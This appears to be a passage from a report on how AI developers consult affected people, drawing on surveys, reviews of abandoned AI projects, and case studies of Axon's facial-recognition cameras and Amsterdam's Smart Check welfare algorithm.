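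Developers tend to wait until they have something to show. Eight interviewees said most outside involvement came late, and the most common methods in the survey were prototype testing (42 per cent) and usability testing (41 per cent). Waiting is reasonable in that most people find it easier to comment on a screen than on a plan. But an applicant who tries out a form can say that a question is confusing, and has little chance to say that the council shouldn't use its own past decisions to work out who is in need. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies and civil society groups, makes a similar distinction in draft guidance. Asking users which chatbot persona they prefer is user testing, while stakeholder engagement would also consider what happens to people who come to depend on the persona for wellness advice.

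The results of consultation can also be unwelcome. Eight interviewees saw possible conflicts with their company's commercial interests, and seven said the results might contradict what managers or colleagues already believed. One said that "people are managing egos and careers". Another reported pressure to get the answers managers wanted. The same person had identified serious risks to a vulnerable group, but said the managers cared only about the company's reputation: "when it's bad press and it's gonna affect our numbers, we'll do a bit".

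Even a finding that managers accept may not reach anyone with the authority to act on it. Survey respondents said that developers (44 per cent), senior executives (35 per cent) and lawyers (35 per cent) decided whom to involve, while few named ethics leads (14 per cent) or user researchers (9 per cent). Nearly half of the interviewees said it was hard to get colleagues to act on what they had learned. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies, and more than 120 of them also mention weak organisational support. Staff who check for harm often have to fit into schedules and budgets that product teams set, and they usually can't delay a launch to act on a finding.

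The National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025) records a similar observation from a 2024 workshop. Ovetta Sampson of Google said companies had become better at writing principles into policies and requirements, but could still fail to build them into products, especially when employees had too little incentive to follow the policies.

Law can provide an incentive. Only 28 per cent of survey respondents chose legal requirements as a reason to involve stakeholders, but those who did ranked them as their second most important reason. Legal or compliance teams took part in 59 per cent of projects for regulated industries and 29 per cent of other projects. Affected non-users took part in 17 per cent of regulated projects and 5 per cent of others, but this difference could be due to chance because the researchers made 15 such comparisons. On this evidence,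 regulation does more to involve lawyers than to involve the people a project could harm. Regulation also helps staff who want to do more, because Deng and colleagues found that these staff often cite legal risk to persuade managers to fund the work. Customer demand helps too, but it doesn't come from affected people who aren't customers, such as those who never apply for housing.

### Has practice improved?

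Researchers who study participation in AI often start from a ladder that Sherry Arnstein, an American writer on city planning, published in 1969. It ranks forms of public participation by how much power they give citizens. Kallina and colleagues describe two reviews of academic AI projects. In most of the 80 articles that one review covered, researchers involved stakeholders without letting them influence the main objectives. Corbett and colleagues found much the same when they placed recent projects on Arnstein's ladder. Groves and colleagues studied practitioners in companies who already liked the idea of public participation. These practitioners knew the recommended methods but rarely saw anyone use them at work, partly because of the time and money involved.

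More recent studies show some improvement. According to Deng and colleagues, studies before 2022 found little sign that companies involved users in work on responsible AI. Since 2023, researchers have described companies that ask users to test and audit systems, or that add users' complaints to formal audits. In studies from 2024 and 2025, some teams also look for bias while they are still defining the problem, a stage when earlier teams often ignored it.

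Companies still involve users mostly through intermediaries and after settling the main features. In two of the studies, teams tried to bring in specialists to evaluate a model but couldn't pay them or match their schedules. Deng and colleagues report on users, specialists and data labellers, but say much less about people who are affected by a system but don't use it. Kallina and colleagues found that these people are rarely involved.

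Most of this evidence comes from practitioners' accounts of themselves. Interviews were the main method in 106 of the 161 studies, and each study usually recruited different people, so part of the apparent change may come from who took part. Vaast avoided this problem by interviewing the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. They thought people around them had begun to take AI ethics more seriously. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show whether their products changed. The review was published in August 2026, but its evidence ends in August 2025, so it can't show whether companies have responded to the EU's new enforcement powers.

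### Can consultation make things worse?

Critics worry that consultation can lend legitimacy to a decision that managers have already made, which researchers call "participation-washing". The council could sign a contract for the scoring system, invite applicants to comment only on the wording of its letters, and then announce that it had consulted them. Anyone who objected later would seem to have missed their chance. Ajmani and colleagues cite examples from Corbett and colleagues' review in which researchers tried to "fix" participants' opinions instead of engaging with them.

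Consultation also takes work from people who may get nothing for it. At the National Academies workshop, Gloria Washington of Howard University said that communities often get involved only after something has hurt them, and then have to spend their own time and money. Washington was helping to build a collection of recordings of African American Vernacular English. The project had too little money to pay participants, which slowed the work and made it harder to win people's trust. In the housing case, the council pays the consultant who runs a workshop, but a mother who misses a shift to attend loses a day's wages.

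Limited consultation can still find problems. Deng and colleagues report that users who test systems uncover unusual cases that companies' own teams might overlook. If five applicants try the council's form and two say they would be afraid to answer the question about violence, the council can fix the question. That protects other women, even though the five had no power over the decision to use scores.

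This is a good reason to run the test, but it doesn't answer the objection about legitimacy. A council that says "five people tried our form and we changed a question" is describing something useful, but saying that applicants helped to shape the system would imply an agreement they never gave. Kallina and colleagues suggest using different terms for different activities, so that a company can't consult a few experts and call it participation by affected communities.

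### Conditions for making it count

Participants need to know what they can change. IEAI, an institute for AI ethics at the Technical University of Munich, concluded from a participation process in Amsterdam that clear and transparent objectives were essential for keeping people's expectations realistic (IEAI, 2025). The council could tell applicants at the start that they can still reject the police check but that the council must allocate flats by need.

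Ajmani and colleagues propose a stricter test, a three-step ladder. People must have enough information to decide whether to take part, then be free to agree or refuse, and then be able to shape the result. Each step depends on the one below it. The middle step is a problem for public services, because an applicant who needs a flat can't refuse the scoring system, even if they can refuse a workshop. Partnership on AI doesn't think types of engagement necessarily form a hierarchy, since informing people and letting them decide serve different purposes. That seems right for choosing a method, but the ladder is more useful for checking whether an organisation has given people as much influence as it claims.

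Tawanna Dillahunt of the University of Michigan told the National Academies workshop that she had moved from traditional participatory design to sharing decisions with communities from the start. She said early involvement makes a team much more likely to anticipate harms and deal with them before deployment. Kallina and colleagues want the law to require an impact assessment at the very start, in which a company explains how it agreed on the objective with affected communities. This would require the company to consult them before choosing the objective or disclose that it hadn't.

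People also have more influence if they can withhold something the organisation needs. Thomas Kochan of MIT gave the workshop two examples. Kaiser Permanente, an American health-care company, let its workers and their unions help design new facilities and the technology in them, and strikes by American actors and writers led to limits on the use of AI. Housing applicants can't strike, but the council could give them some of the same leverage by withholding the supplier's final payment until every serious objection has a written answer, much as Stanford's reviewers can delay a research grant. The council should also pay applicants for their time.

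### What the records of abandoned projects show

In a public database of 2,109 AI incidents and controversies, Chappidi and Singh found 91 systems that organisations had abandoned. They also surveyed 28 practitioners, who described 12 projects that their organisations had abandoned. The table shows the reasons, and most projects had more than one.

| Reason | 91 public cases | 12 projects from the survey |
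|---|---|---|
| Ethical concerns | 81 | 3 |
| Stakeholder feedback | 45 | 6 |
| Legal concerns | 37 | 1 |
| Problems with data, models or testing | 23 | 11 |
| Priorities or management | 10 | 8 |
| Lack of money, time or skills | 4 | 6 |

(Some of the counts for the public cases differ slightly elsewhere in the paper.)

Organisations dropped 85 per cent of the systems in the public cases after deployment, and only about 5 per cent at the proposal stage. Projects that end in a planning meeting seldom make the news, so early analysis may stop more projects than the public cases show. In the survey, six of the 12 projects ended while the team was still defining the problem or collecting data.

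Ethical concerns played a part in three of the 12, but all three also had technical problems, so the survey has no example of an ethical concern stopping a project on its own. Most respondents said they had no formal process for deciding whether to go ahead. When early analysis does stop a project, the reason may usually be that someone realises the system won't work or will cost too much. Stopping a project for those reasons can still prevent harm, since a system that can't measure what it is supposed to measure will probably treat people badly.

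One of the three was a project to identify operations, apparently in fishing, with a high risk of labour abuses. The team stopped at the planning stage, and its respondent mentioned that it was difficult to get reliable records of which vessels had offended. The link between the analysis and the decision is fairly direct here, although it rests on one person's account. Chappidi and Singh contrast this with an algorithm for predicting criminality, whose developers also couldn't measure what they wanted to predict but abandoned the algorithm only after building it.

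The reason an organisation gives may not be the main one. Critics said that Alpaca, a language model from Stanford, could spread misinformation. When the university took it down, a spokesperson mentioned only the cost of maintaining it. The criticism may have made the cost seem less worthwhile, but an outsider can't tell. It is also hard to tell why the telemedicine start-up gave up ranking doctors, because it did so after both the analysts' warning and the doctors' refusal to cooperate.

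### Two public cases

Axon, an American company that makes police body cameras, is the clearest example of a company changing a product because of advice. Its AI ethics board led it to give up facial recognition temporarily in 2019, according to an Associated Press story in the Daily Herald. The board's influence is unusually easy to see because the advice concerned a specific product and the company followed it publicly.

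Six years later, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon cameras that can recognise faces. The Edmonton Police Service's *Police begin Proof of Concept testing of Facial Recognition* (2025) describes a limited trial, and Ada Derana's *AI-powered police body cameras get tested in Canada* (2025) reports a watch list of about 7,000 people. Barry Friedman, a former chair of the ethics board, objected that Axon was moving ahead without enough public debate, testing or expert scrutiny. Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, replied that the trial was early field research and not a product launch. The board's advice therefore delayed the use of face recognition, but the delay was useful only if Axon spent it answering the board's objections, and Friedman doubts that it did.

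The second case, which is similar to the housing example, is Smart Check, an algorithm Amsterdam developed to help staff decide which welfare applications to investigate. It calculated a risk score from data such as people's addresses, families, income and earlier claims, according to the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?*. The city did much of what guidance recommends. It spent three years on research and development, tried to reduce bias, and made the algorithm show which data had led to a recommendation, according to Openresearch.amsterdam. It also consulted a participation council of up to 15 citizens and representatives of interest groups. Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024) describes the council's input on the algorithm's design and use as valuable.

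Braun, Geiger and Guo report in *L'expérience de l'aide sociale basée sur l'IA* that Hans de Zwart, a digital rights campaigner, was astonished to hear in February 2023 that the city wanted an algorithm to assess every application. He had been informally advising the city for nearly two years. The pilot began in April anyway and ran until August.

Amsterdam then abandoned the project, as the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) recounts. *Researchworthiness*, the entry for Smart Check in the official Dutch Algorithm Register, lists assessments of data protection and human rights and gives September 2023 as the end date. Early analysis probably made the algorithm easier to explain, and it may be why the city ran a limited pilot first. But neither the assessments nor the objections stopped the pilot, and the city gave up only afterwards,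 so the pilot probably had more influence on that decision. Amsterdam also discontinued the participation council in 2024, so the same body can't advise on the next system.

### Warnings that didn't stop a project

Five respondents in Chappidi and Singh's survey described projects that they thought their organisation should have stopped but didn't. One was a system for detecting disease outbreaks. In another, a client wanted software to extract details from leases. The respondent warned that the model might invent some of them, but the client "favored an AI-integrated solution first". These accounts show that a team can identify a problem early and still be overruled, so better foresight wouldn't have helped. They are the objectors' own accounts, however, and don't prove that the systems caused harm.

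The effect of a successful objection may not last. Chappidi and Singh found several systems that organisations had suspended in one place or for a time and then brought back. Uber stopped testing driverless cars in Tempe, Arizona, but continued in Pittsburgh. Malta halted a video surveillance programme and years later appointed a new board to oversee it. Sometimes a company removes only the feature that people object to, as HireVue did when it dropped facial analysis from its software for screening job applicants. Many survey respondents also expected their organisations to return to abandoned projects, for instance when they had more time or staff. Chappidi and Singh recommend writing down what would have to change before work could restart. Such a record might have given Axon and its critics an agreed standard for judging the Edmonton trial.

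Only two of the 161 studies in Deng and colleagues' review used controlled experiments, and it would be difficult to persuade companies to choose at random which projects to analyse. A simpler option is for an organisation to keep its plan from before the analysis and record the reason for each later change. If the council's March plan treated a blank answer as "no", and its May plan sent blanks to a caseworker because of a call to the domestic-violence charity, the record would show what the call had changed.
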